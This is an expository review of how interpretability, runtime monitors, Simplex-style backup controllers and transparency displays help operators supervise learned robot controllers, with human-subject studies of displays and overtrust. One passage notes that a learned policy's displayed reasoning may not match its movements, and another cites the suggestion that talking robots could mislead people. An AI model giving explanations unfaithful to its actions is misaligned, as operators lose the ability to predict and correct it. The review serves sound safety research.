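A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost perfectly by the usual measure, the share of variance it keeps, and still lose information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues tested this by running policies on the reconstructions instead of the original activations. When the autoencoder handled each of π0.5's 50 upcoming actions separately, success fell from 89.9% to 81.3%. When they averaged the 50 together and used the same reconstruction for all of them, success fell to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction kept over 95% of the variance.

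Averaging removes the differences between stages of a movement, such as approaching an object and gripping it. The variance score probably did not reflect this loss because the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct the average rather than the 50 separate lists. The damage also depended on how the researchers inserted the reconstruction. In small tests on three other models, averaging did far less damage when they kept the original activations and added only their edit. They did not try this on π0.5.

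Reconstructions can fail even without averaging. The original OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make the model choose the wrong one. Reconstructions that kept 87% to 96% of the variance reduced its success to zero at every layer except the last.

Variance is a poor guide because it counts all differences between activations, whether or not they affect the movement. If 97% of the variance in the search robot's activations came from the lighting and 3% from the position of the door, a reconstruction could keep 97% of the variance and lose the door's position. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* gives more weight to errors that change the predicted action. The resulting reconstructions kept less of the variance but preserved the policy's actions better. Before building an operator's display from a reconstruction, engineers should therefore check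 that the robot still works when it runs on that reconstruction.

### What an operator can use today

Researchers have used these methods to explain failures, but nobody appears to have tested whether they help an operator supervise a live robot. The study by Grant and colleagues had no human participants.

Ahmed and colleagues have come closest with MIND, a monitor that compares a policy's named features with their usual pattern in successful runs. It raises an alarm when the features depart too far from that pattern, and a language model describes the responsible features in a short note. On a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. The alarm typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The researchers calculated this from recordings, so no operator had a chance to act on the alarms.

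The notes were less successful than the alarms. Only 3 of the 8 that the researchers could score named the right failure. The most common mistake was confusing a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had failed to place. For now, an operator would do better to treat such an alarm as a reason to stop the robot and look. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a simpler monitor that uses probes to estimate the robot's progress through its task. It flags a failure when that progress is abnormal, but does not identify the cause.

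A search robot would also enter buildings unlike any in its recordings, and autoencoders can work poorly in new settings. In the first layer of X-VLA, one autoencoder preserved 99% of the variance in the simulated environment it was trained on, but only 34% in another. A monitor that relied on such an autoencoder could raise false alarms or miss failures just because the building was new.

Engineers can make better use of these methods because they have time to run more tests. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* reports a feature in π0.5 that became active when the robot missed a grasp and tried again. The researchers used it to find similar moments in the training data, about 1.4% of the total, and retrained the policy so that it didn't learn from them. The new policy took several times longer to reopen its gripper after a missed grasp but still completed ordinary tasks. This is good evidence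 of where in the data the robot had learned to recover from mistakes.

Grant and colleagues also suggest rules that an operator could apply just by watching the robot. If it moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the part of the network that produces movements. If it never commits to a movement, the fault is more likely in the part that processes images and language. These rules apply only to models with separate parts for these two jobs. They also come largely from failures the researchers caused by altering activations, so they need testing on ordinary failures.

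## The case for reliability over understanding

Engineers with full access to a network still struggle to explain a single missed grasp, so it may be unrealistic to expect an operator to understand a learned controller in the middle of a rescue. Some engineers and philosophers think operators don't need to, just as most drivers benefit from anti-lock brakes without being able to explain them. They think a search robot's operator needs a record of how often it finds people in similar buildings, a list of the conditions in which it fails, and a stop control that always works.

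### The argument from medicine

Defenders of opaque diagnostic software point out that doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also sometimes done harm by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for many years because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved this.

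If a mechanism is poorly understood, a careful test of its results can deserve more trust than an explanation. When a robot reports "Turning left: sound detected," it is giving a plausible theory that nobody has checked. An operator would learn more about whether to rely on the robot from a hundred runs in test buildings.

Critics of opaque software often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so using the network to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Critics conclude that doctors should be able to read such a model and spot the problem, while defenders of opaque software would have the hospital test the network on the exact decision it will be used for. Either remedy could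 work, but testing depends on somebody thinking of the right test, just as someone running a drill for a search robot has to think of removing the volunteers' orange vests to check that the robot can find people without them.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Aspirin stays the same, but a manufacturer can update a robot's policy overnight and make its track record out of date. A doctor can question a diagnosis before acting on it, but a robot acts many times a second, which leaves its operator no time to question each action. Doctors also do without explanations mainly because nobody has them, whereas engineers understand a robot's wheels and brakes about as well as they understand bridges, so for those parts they can have both a good track record and an explanation.

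Some philosophers of medicine also object that an accurate diagnosis helps nobody until a doctor interprets it and a patient accepts it. A less accurate system that doctors can understand might therefore lead to better health. For robots, the equivalent of patient health is how well the operator and robot perform together, which a test of the robot alone doesn't measure.

### Which decisions need a reason

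Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision itself and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it. Robbins expects a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing.

Robbins gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human call-takers, and detected cardiac arrests 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins thinks accuracy is all that matters here, because if the software misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. Robbins acknowledges an exception in a footnote, since call-takers might stop listening for the signs themselves. A search robot that alerts its operator to possible survivors carries the same risk, because the operator might stop watching the video.

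Robbins's principle would spare operators a lot of messages. A search robot would not need to explain each small steering correction, but it would need to explain skipping a room, because someone could die as a result. The principle only partly favours reliability, though, because Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. A learned policy could therefore steer the robot but perhaps not choose which rooms to skip, even with an excellent record.

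Robbins also argues that an explanation is useful only if somebody can tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones. But if people already know the acceptable reasons, an engineer can write them into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning.

This works better for loans, where the inputs are figures such as income and debt, than for robots. An engineer can easily write "turn back if there is gas or the battery is low", but the robot may still need a trained network to recognise a person or a staircase. Operators can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list every good one. If they learned that the robot had turned back because of the colour of a door frame, they would know that something was wrong.

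Philosophers still disagree about whether to require AI to be explainable. Buijsman (2026) defends the requirement, which Robbins rejects, in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers who accept an opaque controller still want some guarantee about what the robot will do. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposes getting one from a second, much simpler program. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct and a slow one with a proof. The engineer can run the fast program under these conditions:

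1. It may rearrange the items but can't add, delete or change any.
2. When it finishes, a verified checker goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order.
3. If the order is wrong or the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The result is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program contains. As Sha points out, it would still be correct if a person did the fast sorting.

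A robot's action is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether turning left, for example, was the right choice. Sha's Simplex design for control systems checks whether a simple backup controller could still recover from the state that the action would lead to. Normally a complex controller, such as a learned policy, drives the robot. A monitor rejects any command that might take the robot into a state from which the backup could not recover, and it hands control to the backup if the robot gets too close to such a state. It allows all other commands, even if they are poor choices.

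The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha was writing. Sha says that the normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied Simplex to two machines with neural networks, a rover and a Furuta pendulum (a pole on a rotating arm that the controller has to keep upright). They ran the network in one isolated section of a chip and the monitor and backup in another, so that a cyberattack or a late output in the first section could not disable the second. For the pendulum, they could estimate mathematically the set of states from which the backup would recover.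 They found it hard to write equations that covered every danger the rover might meet, so they relied on limits for its speed and its distance from obstacles. They report that in both machines the backup prevented faults caused by the network.

The backup can restrict the main controller more than necessary. If engineers can prove only that the search robot's backup works below 0.2 metres per second, the learned policy has to stay below that speed even where it could safely go faster. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving a mobile robot several backups and working out which states are safe in the current conditions as it drives. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a controller trained to imitate demonstrations.

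A backup may also be too complicated to prove safe in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the need for such a proof by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. The backup has to supply a complete sequence of commands that would keep the robot safe. If the sequence passes, the main controller can act and the monitor stores the sequence. If a later sequence fails the check, the robot follows the stored one.

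### Safety as a separate process

*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) also separates safety from the main controller, but uses rules that run in parallel with that controller. Each rule reads the sensors and can slow or stop particular motors. The main controller can't override a rule. If one rule calls for "slow" and another for "stop", the robot stops.

Woodman and colleagues wrote 22 rules for a simulated robot that sorted parts, sometimes alongside a person. One rule stopped the robot when it detected a sudden drop, and another slowed it when it detected a human. To test the system, they made the controller send a false command to drive forward while the robot was at a table. The rule for tables blocked the command, which would otherwise have caused a collision. They acknowledge that this was the expected result. The test shows that a rule works when the robot's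 sensors detect the hazard, but not that the 22 rules cover every hazard.

One of their rules, based on an international safety standard, allows the robot to move near a person only if:

speed × stopping time + minimum gap < distance to the person

This is cautious, because it treats the robot as if it travelled at full speed until the moment it stopped. A closer estimate for the search robot would be:

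vt + v²/2a + m < d

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the longest delay before it starts to brake, a is how quickly it slows down, m is the minimum gap and d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Suppose t is 0.4 seconds, a is 1 metre per second squared, and m is 0.1 metres.

| Speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Distance needed, closer estimate | Distance needed, cautious rule |
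|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.125 m | 0.43 m | 0.55 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.8 m | 2.0 m | 2.9 m | 4.9 m |

If the learned policy drives towards an injured person at 1 m/s, the monitor has to brake when they are 1 metre away, and the robot stops at least 10 cm short of them. The backup could also let the robot continue more slowly, for example at 0.6 metres, where the rule permits about 0.68 m/s. Neither response requires anyone to know why the policy drove towards the person.

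The guarantee depends on accurate figures for delay and braking. In Woodman and colleagues' system, an average of 218 milliseconds passed between a person appearing and the rule taking effect. An engineer who used that average for the search robot would calculate that it needed only 0.82 metres at 1 m/s. Whenever the delay reached 0.4 seconds, the robot would travel 0.9 metres and hit the person. Engineers therefore need to know the longest possible delay, which is harder to establish than the average. If a wet floor halved the braking, even a robot that started to stop at 1 metre would hit the person at about 0.63 m/s.

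A speed limit also doesn't help with the robot that turns back at a doorway, because the robot can obey every safety rule and still leave the room unsearched. Operators who don't understand the robot can learn how often that happens only from its record.

### Are readable controllers less able?

The case for reliability is strongest if making a controller readable makes it less capable. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, summarised a common view of this trade-off in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. On this view, the most powerful methods, such as neural networks, tend to be the least transparent, while decision trees and written rules are easier to interpret but usually predict less accurately. MIRI valued transparency as a way to make systems more reliable, because engineers can verify a transparent system in ways they can't verify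 an opaque one.

MIRI also questioned this view. A system with 200 written rules may be readable, but one with 100,000 might be no clearer than a statistical model of the same size. Some of what people call transparency may come from a good display rather than the method behind it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected the trade-off in 2019, at least for data whose categories already have a clear meaning. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. Rudin also argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Rudin wanted engineers to build readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact.

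A search robot's camera produces millions of pixels that mean nothing individually, so Rudin's best evidence doesn't settle whether readable models would work for robots. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu ask what people should do if after-the-fact explanations don't work and readable models can't handle large problems. Simplex is one possible answer for robots, because it requires neither after-the-fact explanations nor readable models.

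In 2020, Mathias Lechner and colleagues kept a car in its lane using a controller with only 19 artificial neurons and 253 connections, in an arrangement inspired by the nervous system of a tiny worm. The researchers could examine what individual neurons contributed to the steering. However, a separate and much less readable network first had to turn the camera image into a short list of features. Staying in a lane is also a far narrower task than searching a building.

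Other researchers train a large network and then copy its behaviour into something readable, a process called distillation. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues recorded the actions a trained network chose in many situations and fitted a decision tree to them, giving extra weight to situations where a mistake would be serious. For a simple version of the video game Pong, they proved that the tree never loses. The same year, Abhinav Verma and colleagues produced short programs that drove a simulated racing car. The programs were slower than a neural network but worked better on new tracks.

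The summaries that Hayes and Shah generated describe a controller that runs separately. A distilled controller avoids this weakness because the tree itself chooses the robot's actions once the engineer installs it. If its choices differ from the original network's 2% of the time, the robot may perform better or worse, but the operator is still reading the rules that control the robot. However, the tree for Pong was given the positions of the ball and paddle. A search robot would need a trained network to supply the equivalent information about rubble and people.

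Readability can also directly reduce performance. In 2023, roboticists at the University of Zurich compared two drone-racing controllers. One planned a path, which an operator could read, and then followed it. The other was a learned policy with no explicit path, and it flew faster. The researchers concluded that having to work through a planned path had limited what the first controller could do.

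By 2026, learned policies had a clear lead in coordinating a humanoid's whole body and in handling varied objects, but the published figures don't show how large the lead is. Figure's household trials compared two learned versions, and the success rate for Google's robot on car production lines was reported without a readable system's rate for comparison. Written programs remain a good choice for repetitive work, and engineers can combine a readable plan with learned skills for many other robots.

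### Limits of testing and stopping

A good record covers only the conditions in which someone tested the robot, and even there it takes a surprising amount of testing to rule out rare failures. If a robot fails at a fraction p of doorways, independently each time, its chance of passing n doorways without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires roughly:

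n = 3/p

To demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the robot would have to pass through about 3,000 doorways without failing. A software update could mean repeating the test, and success in a bright test building is weak evidence that the robot can handle dark, dusty doorways.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that the most critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion successful trials. They conclude that testing isn't enough for such systems and that engineers must also understand the critical parts almost completely. They think this is currently infeasible for learned components, so they recommend surrounding those components with simpler guards that engineers can understand. This version of the reliability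 view still requires engineers to understand the guard, though not the learned policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly recommends monitoring learning-enabled systems while they run, because no amount of prior design, testing or proof can guarantee that they will behave only as people anticipated.

Keeping the guard simple is often difficult. A distance sensor can detect that something is a metre away, but telling a person from a curtain usually takes a trained network. If the guard and the learned policy both use the same network, one mistake can make both fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex to perception and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to make shared failures less likely. Even a simple sensor can cause a shared failure. In an example from Woodman and colleagues, a speed sensor that reads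 too low could make the controller accelerate and prevent the safety rules from detecting the excess speed.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A train can usually halt safely, but an aircraft can't, and the Furuta pendulum falls over if its motor stops. A search robot that halts on a staircase may slide down it, and one that halts in a narrow corridor may block the only way out. The backup might need to drive the robot back to the last open space, which takes working sensors and some knowledge of the building.

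The operator's stop button helps only if they know when to press it. At 1 m/s, the robot travels about 25 cm before a person can react, and any delay in the radio signal adds to that distance. An operator who can't predict what the robot will do next has to wait until it does something visibly wrong, which may be too late.

Operators also need to understand the safety controller. One rule in Woodman and colleagues' system stops the wheels when the floor is too wet. On the search robot, the same rule might stop the wheels on a polished floor if its sensor registered the shine as moisture. Their system also stops the robot if two rules produce contradictory commands. In either case, an operator who couldn't see which rule was active might blame the learned policy and waste time trying to drive around a problem that wasn't there. But a short list of written rules is easy to display.

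Proving how a robot will behave doesn't give its operator an accurate mental model of it. Engineers might prove that a search robot always slows down near obstacles, while its operator believes that it slows down because it recognises people. The operator might then assume that a robot moving at full speed has no survivors near it, and stop checking the video. Another operator might correctly predict what the robot does at 34 of 40 doorways, but have no proof of what it will do at the next one. Safety certifiers need the proof, but to correct the first operator's mistake, someone also has to explain what the robot responds to.

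## Whether operators do better when they see the decision process

A display of a robot's decisions might correct an operator's false belief about what the robot responds to, or it might just give them more to read. Researchers have tested such displays on strangers watching a small robot, on volunteers acting as drone operators, and on licensed nuclear operators in a simulator. The displays often helped, but few of the experiments put anyone in charge of a robot.

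### Strangers watching R5

Wortham and colleagues tested R5's display, which lights up the drive that is controlling the robot. They first sent 45 people a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and meeting a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also showed the robot's plan running. They matched the two groups as closely as they could, especially for gender and number of programmers. They asked everyone to describe in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 marks, for a maximum of 6.

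In a second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes and filled in much the same questionnaire. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the plan during some periods and was off during others.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, online | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Average score, science centre | 1.89 | 3.52 |
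| Said they understood the robot's aim, online | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, science centre | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking, online | 36% | 65% |
| Said the robot was thinking, science centre | 46% | 56% |

The differences in score are too large to be explained by chance. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the display would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about three times in four. Scores also varied more among people who saw the display, which suggests that it helped some of them a great deal and others hardly at all.

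Many people were more confident than accurate. In the science centre, 89% of those who saw the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but on average they scored only a little over half marks. Even people with science or engineering degrees made wild guesses. One thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket, and another thought it was looking for certain colours. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from the surroundings and what they already know about robots. The shoppers who explained their choice of stocking by its quality instead of its position may have done something similar.

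Wortham and colleagues expected the display to make R5 seem more like a machine, but online viewers who saw it were more likely to say that the robot was thinking. They were no more likely to call it intelligent. Wortham and colleagues think the number of steps in the plan may have surprised people who assumed driving around a pen was easy. In the science centre, the difference in how many people said the robot was thinking was smaller and could be due to chance.

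### Weaknesses of the R5 experiments

One researcher marked all the answers without knowing who had seen the display, although answers that repeated the display's labels could have revealed this. A second marker would have shown whether the marks were consistent.

The online questionnaire also asked why the robot stopped every so often. Wortham and colleagues meant the periods when R5 was asleep, but some viewers thought the question was about its brief pauses to scan for obstacles, so the researchers left it out of the scores. Only one person who saw the display gave the intended answer, although the Sleep drive lit up every time. An operator can evidently see the cause of a robot's behaviour on a screen and still not connect the two.

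The researchers reworded the question for the science centre and counted it, and six people got it right. The paper still gives the maximum score as 6, but four questions worth two marks each should make it 8. The average with the display would then be 44%, not 59%. This wouldn't change the comparison between the groups, but people would have understood even less of what R5 was doing.

The monitor was on in some periods and off in others, so the two groups could contain different kinds of visitor. Those who saw the display were eight years younger on average, and nine of the 27 had a science or engineering degree, compared with five of the 28 who didn't see it. The online experiment avoided this problem by matching the groups and found a similar difference, so the visitors' backgrounds probably don't explain the result.

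The display also contained some of the answers. A person who read the label "Detect Human" could write that the robot was looking for people without knowing when it would start looking or what would trigger the search. None of the questions was about what R5 would do next. Everyone was an observer, so nobody had to direct the robot or deal with the consequences of misunderstanding it.

### Hearing the plan instead of watching it

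The operator of a search robot may not be able to watch the robot's plan on a screen while watching the video for survivors. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot R5 speak its decisions aloud instead. People understood R5 significantly better when it spoke than when it was silent, and the improvement was comparable to that from showing its plan on a screen.

Speech may also make people overconfident. In a doctoral thesis on these experiments, Wortham found that viewers were much more likely to say they understood a talking robot when they watched it on video, and suggested that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. An operator who keeps hearing sensible remarks may stop checking whether they have understood the robot.

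The robot's appearance also affects how well people understand it. When Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on R5, people found it more likeable and more intelligent, although it behaved almost identically. They also understood it better, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the display helped them less than it did without the cover, and Wortham thinks the cover drew their attention away from the display.

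In a later experiment with 45 people, Wortham and colleagues put the display on a phone. Of those who answered the question, 17 of 20 with the phone display said they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without it. The groups did not differ in how many said the robot was thinking. The researchers printed a selection of people's answers but didn't score their understanding. Some people with the display correctly wrote that R5 was trying to detect humans, but someone in each group wrote that it was occasionally taking pictures, although it carried no recording equipment. The experiment therefore shows that a display can increase trust, but it doesn't show that people with the display had better reason to trust R5.

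### A task with FAMILIAR

Hindemith and colleagues recruited 81 people online and gave each 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot three regions of an apartment, such as the kitchen. The robot ran on FAMILIAR, the controller designed for people with no background in computing. To teach it a region, a person had to move an on-screen figure into the robot's view, type a command that made the robot follow, lead it to the right place, and type a second command to say they had arrived.

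Everyone first watched a video about how the controller worked. About half then followed a tutorial in which they programmed the robot's behaviours for the task, while the rest watched a video of the finished program. Within each group, about half saw a diagram with the live display of which conditions held, and the others saw the same diagram without it.

| People who taught all three regions | Watched a video | Programmed the robot |
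|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Live display | 17 of 21 (81%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

After the task, people answered multiple-choice questions about the controller. Those who had programmed it knew significantly more but were no more successful at the task. Programming also took time, so the knowledge may still have been useful. Of the 27 people who failed, 18 didn't teach the robot any regions, and 14 of those 18 had been asked to program it. Hindemith and colleagues found that these 14 had finished programming too late or not at all. People who programmed the robot also found the system harder to use.

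The live display, by contrast, didn't measurably increase people's knowledge, yet the group that had the display without the programming did best. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that their questions missed something these people had learned. Another possibility is that people didn't need to learn the rules because they could read each rule's current state on the display.

Among people who completed the task, those with the live display also moved out of the robot's sight less often, about 6.7 times on average compared with 9.2 for those without it. Both this difference and the difference in success, 81% against 65%, could be due to chance. Hindemith and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in success, and a gap at least that large would appear in roughly three out of ten experiments of this size even if the display had no effect.

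The live display did not help people who also had the programming. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that the programming had overloaded them.

People who completed the task knew more about the controller than those who failed, especially about its behaviours, the conditions for each and how it chose between them. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that knowledge improves the interaction. However, they measured knowledge after the task, so people may have learned more because they succeeded and saw more of the robot's behaviour. Quick learners may also have been better both at the task and at learning about the controller. To show that knowledge causes success, a researcher would have to teach some people more than others without taking up their time, then compare how well the groups did.

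People who rated the robot as less human-like were more likely to succeed. The paper gives two p-values for this result, 0.0518 in the text and 0.0158 in a table, probably because someone swapped two digits. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Only the figure in the table meets that threshold. People gave these ratings after the task, so failing may have affected how they saw the robot.

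Seeing the robot as human-like could still plausibly do harm. Of the people who failed, some typed to it as if it were a chatbot that would always answer. Others got it to follow them to a region but never typed the command saying they had arrived, which a human companion might not have needed. Yet people who saw the robot as more human-like rated the system easier to use, so a manufacturer that relied on user ratings could easily choose the wrong design.

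### Judging a machine's proposals

Many operators spend more time approving plans than steering. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had each participant act as an operator managing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander intended. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

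Participants performed better when the agent was more transparent, and they didn't take longer or report a higher workload. They also trusted the agent more, although it was wrong just as often at every level of transparency. Chen and colleagues had argued that a good display should lower trust in an unreliable machine. The extra trust apparently did little harm in this experiment, since performance rose along with it.

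*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two experiments based on Chen and colleagues' three levels. More transparency increased trust only up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes user tests with a ground robot and a team of vehicles. Transparency improved overall team performance and helped people match their trust to what the agent could do.

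Operators may use a robot differently depending on why they trust it. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. People relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, and rejected more of its mistakes when their trust came mainly from its transparency. A search robot's operator needs to rely on the robot as well as catch its mistakes, because a robot that is usually right is only useful if the operator accepts most of what it does.

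### What the reviews found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies published up to January 2021. The results depended on the operator's job.

| Operator's job | Studies | Performance with more transparency | Workload with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | 6 | Usually more accurate decisions, but mixed response times | No change |
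| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment | Mostly lower, but higher in one study |
| Only monitoring | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed |

None of the 17 studies found that transparency made people's decisions about proposals less accurate, but 12 of them used students or other people without relevant expertise. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were ordinary drivers. The smallest study had 10 participants. The review didn't cover trust.

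In the supervision study that found higher workload, people watched a simple robot follow a track and put it back when it strayed. The robot explained its actions in text, such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." Adding the purpose of the turn, to avoid a collision, didn't improve people's awareness of the situation, probably because they could already guess the purpose. The researchers attributed the higher workload to the extra reading. Operators of robots that write out their reasoning before every movement could have much more to read.

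*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides the most realistic evidence, from tests of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two of three experiments, displays showed what the automatic controllers were doing next to the equipment they controlled. With these displays, the operators responded faster to faults, noticed more of them, achieved more of their goals and reported a lower workload. In the second experiment, their awareness also improved when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

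In the third experiment, a software agent started up the whole plant while separate screens showed the agent's current and past activities. The operators noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less of the system information than they did without those screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the screens drew their attention away from the plant. But this experiment changed both the kind of automation and the position of the information, so it can't show which change made the operators do worse.

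A search robot's operator could face the same difficulty if the plan is on one screen and the video on another. A designer could put a short reason on the video itself. For example, if a shiny patch of floor stopped the robot, the label "drop detected" could appear over that patch. The operator would then be looking at the floor while reading the label, and could see straight away that there was no drop.

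One study in the review raised a different concern. Airline pilots acted as ground operators and judged software's recommendations of where to land when the planned airport was unavailable. They checked the recommendations less when the software was more transparent. This would save time if the display had already given them the information they needed, but it would be dangerous if they checked less because the reasons sounded good.

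Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* statistically combined ten studies to estimate the average benefit, which a count of favourable results can't show. The combined results didn't establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Some displays may still help while others distract, which could leave the average close to zero or too uncertain to tell. According to the summary of a talk by Rajabiyazdi on the website of TorCHI, a Toronto group for human-computer interaction research, there is little evidence that transparency works as a general principle, because studies in similar settings contradict one another.

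This conclusion is more cautious than that of van de Merwe and colleagues, but compatible with it. The nuclear experiments alone showed both a clear benefit and a clear harm. An engineer who has designed a display for a search robot therefore needs to test it with the robot's operators rather than rely on the average result for other displays.

### Following a robot that is wrong

People may also ignore good evidence that a robot is unreliable. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot during the emergency, even though it had just guided half of them badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come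 in.

The robot didn't show people how it made decisions, so the experiment didn't test whether a display would have helped. It did show that people under pressure may follow a robot they have seen fail. A warning such as "route uncertain" might have to be very prominent to change their minds.

People can also overlook a robot's poor performance if they like its manner. Robohub describes an experiment with BERT2, a humanoid kitchen assistant. Most users preferred a communicative, expressive version to one that made fewer mistakes, even though the expressive version took 50% longer. They responded well when it apologised and looked sad. But an apology doesn't help an operator find out what went wrong or whether it will happen again.

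### Learned controllers

R5 and FAMILIAR have written rules that a display can show directly. Rajabiyazdi also tested a machine-learning system that advised people on when to maintain equipment. The experiment, with 24 people, found no evidence that showing the reasons for the advice helped them rely on the system appropriately or use it more effectively. The experiment was small and didn't involve a robot, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit for operators.

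Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of operators supervising a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model, with and without its reasoning on display. The R5 results may not apply to such a robot, because R5's display shows what its planner ran, whereas a learned policy's written reasoning may not match its movements. If the robot moved for reasons other than those displayed, an operator who understood the text could predict its movements less accurately than without it. A useful trial would therefore have to measure both how faithful the text is and how well operators do with it.

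### Predict, explain and correct

Most of these experiments tested only part of what an operator needs.

| Ability | What people had to do | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Anticipate a robot's movements or recognise when it would do badly | Short explanations and advance training helped, but displays had mixed effects |
| Explain | Say what R5 was doing and why, or answer questions about FAMILIAR | The R5 display helped; for FAMILIAR, programming the robot helped but the live display did not |
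| Correct | Reject a bad plan or respond to a fault | Displays usually helped, but one in a nuclear simulator did harm |

In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi recruited 85 people for a video task that measures how legible and predictable a robot is. The robot folded clothes or picked them up and put them down, and sometimes made mistakes or did something unexpected. It scored highest when it gave short explanations as it worked, and second highest when it gave detailed explanations only when its plan changed. A search robot could use either approach. With the second, it could stay silent until it abandons a room it had planned to search.

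Other experiments asked people what a simulated robotic squad member would do next. In one, which van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people anticipated events better when the display included hazards, constraints and uncertainty. Others with a similar task found no improvement.

Training may help operators predict a robot's behavior even without a live display. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which people learned beforehand how a robot performed in different conditions, including which materials interfered with it. They were then more likely to accept its reports in places without those materials. A search robot's operator who has learned that shiny floors interfere with the drop sensor could likewise judge when to trust the sensor without looking away from the video.

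Correction, in the sense of changing the robot's behaviour as the operator intended, is the least tested ability. Mercado and colleagues' participants could replace a bad plan by choosing another on the screen. When a search robot turns back at a doorway, its operator may have no other plan to choose. If a mistake in the map made the robot turn back, the operator has to find the mistake, correct it and check that the robot then searches the room.

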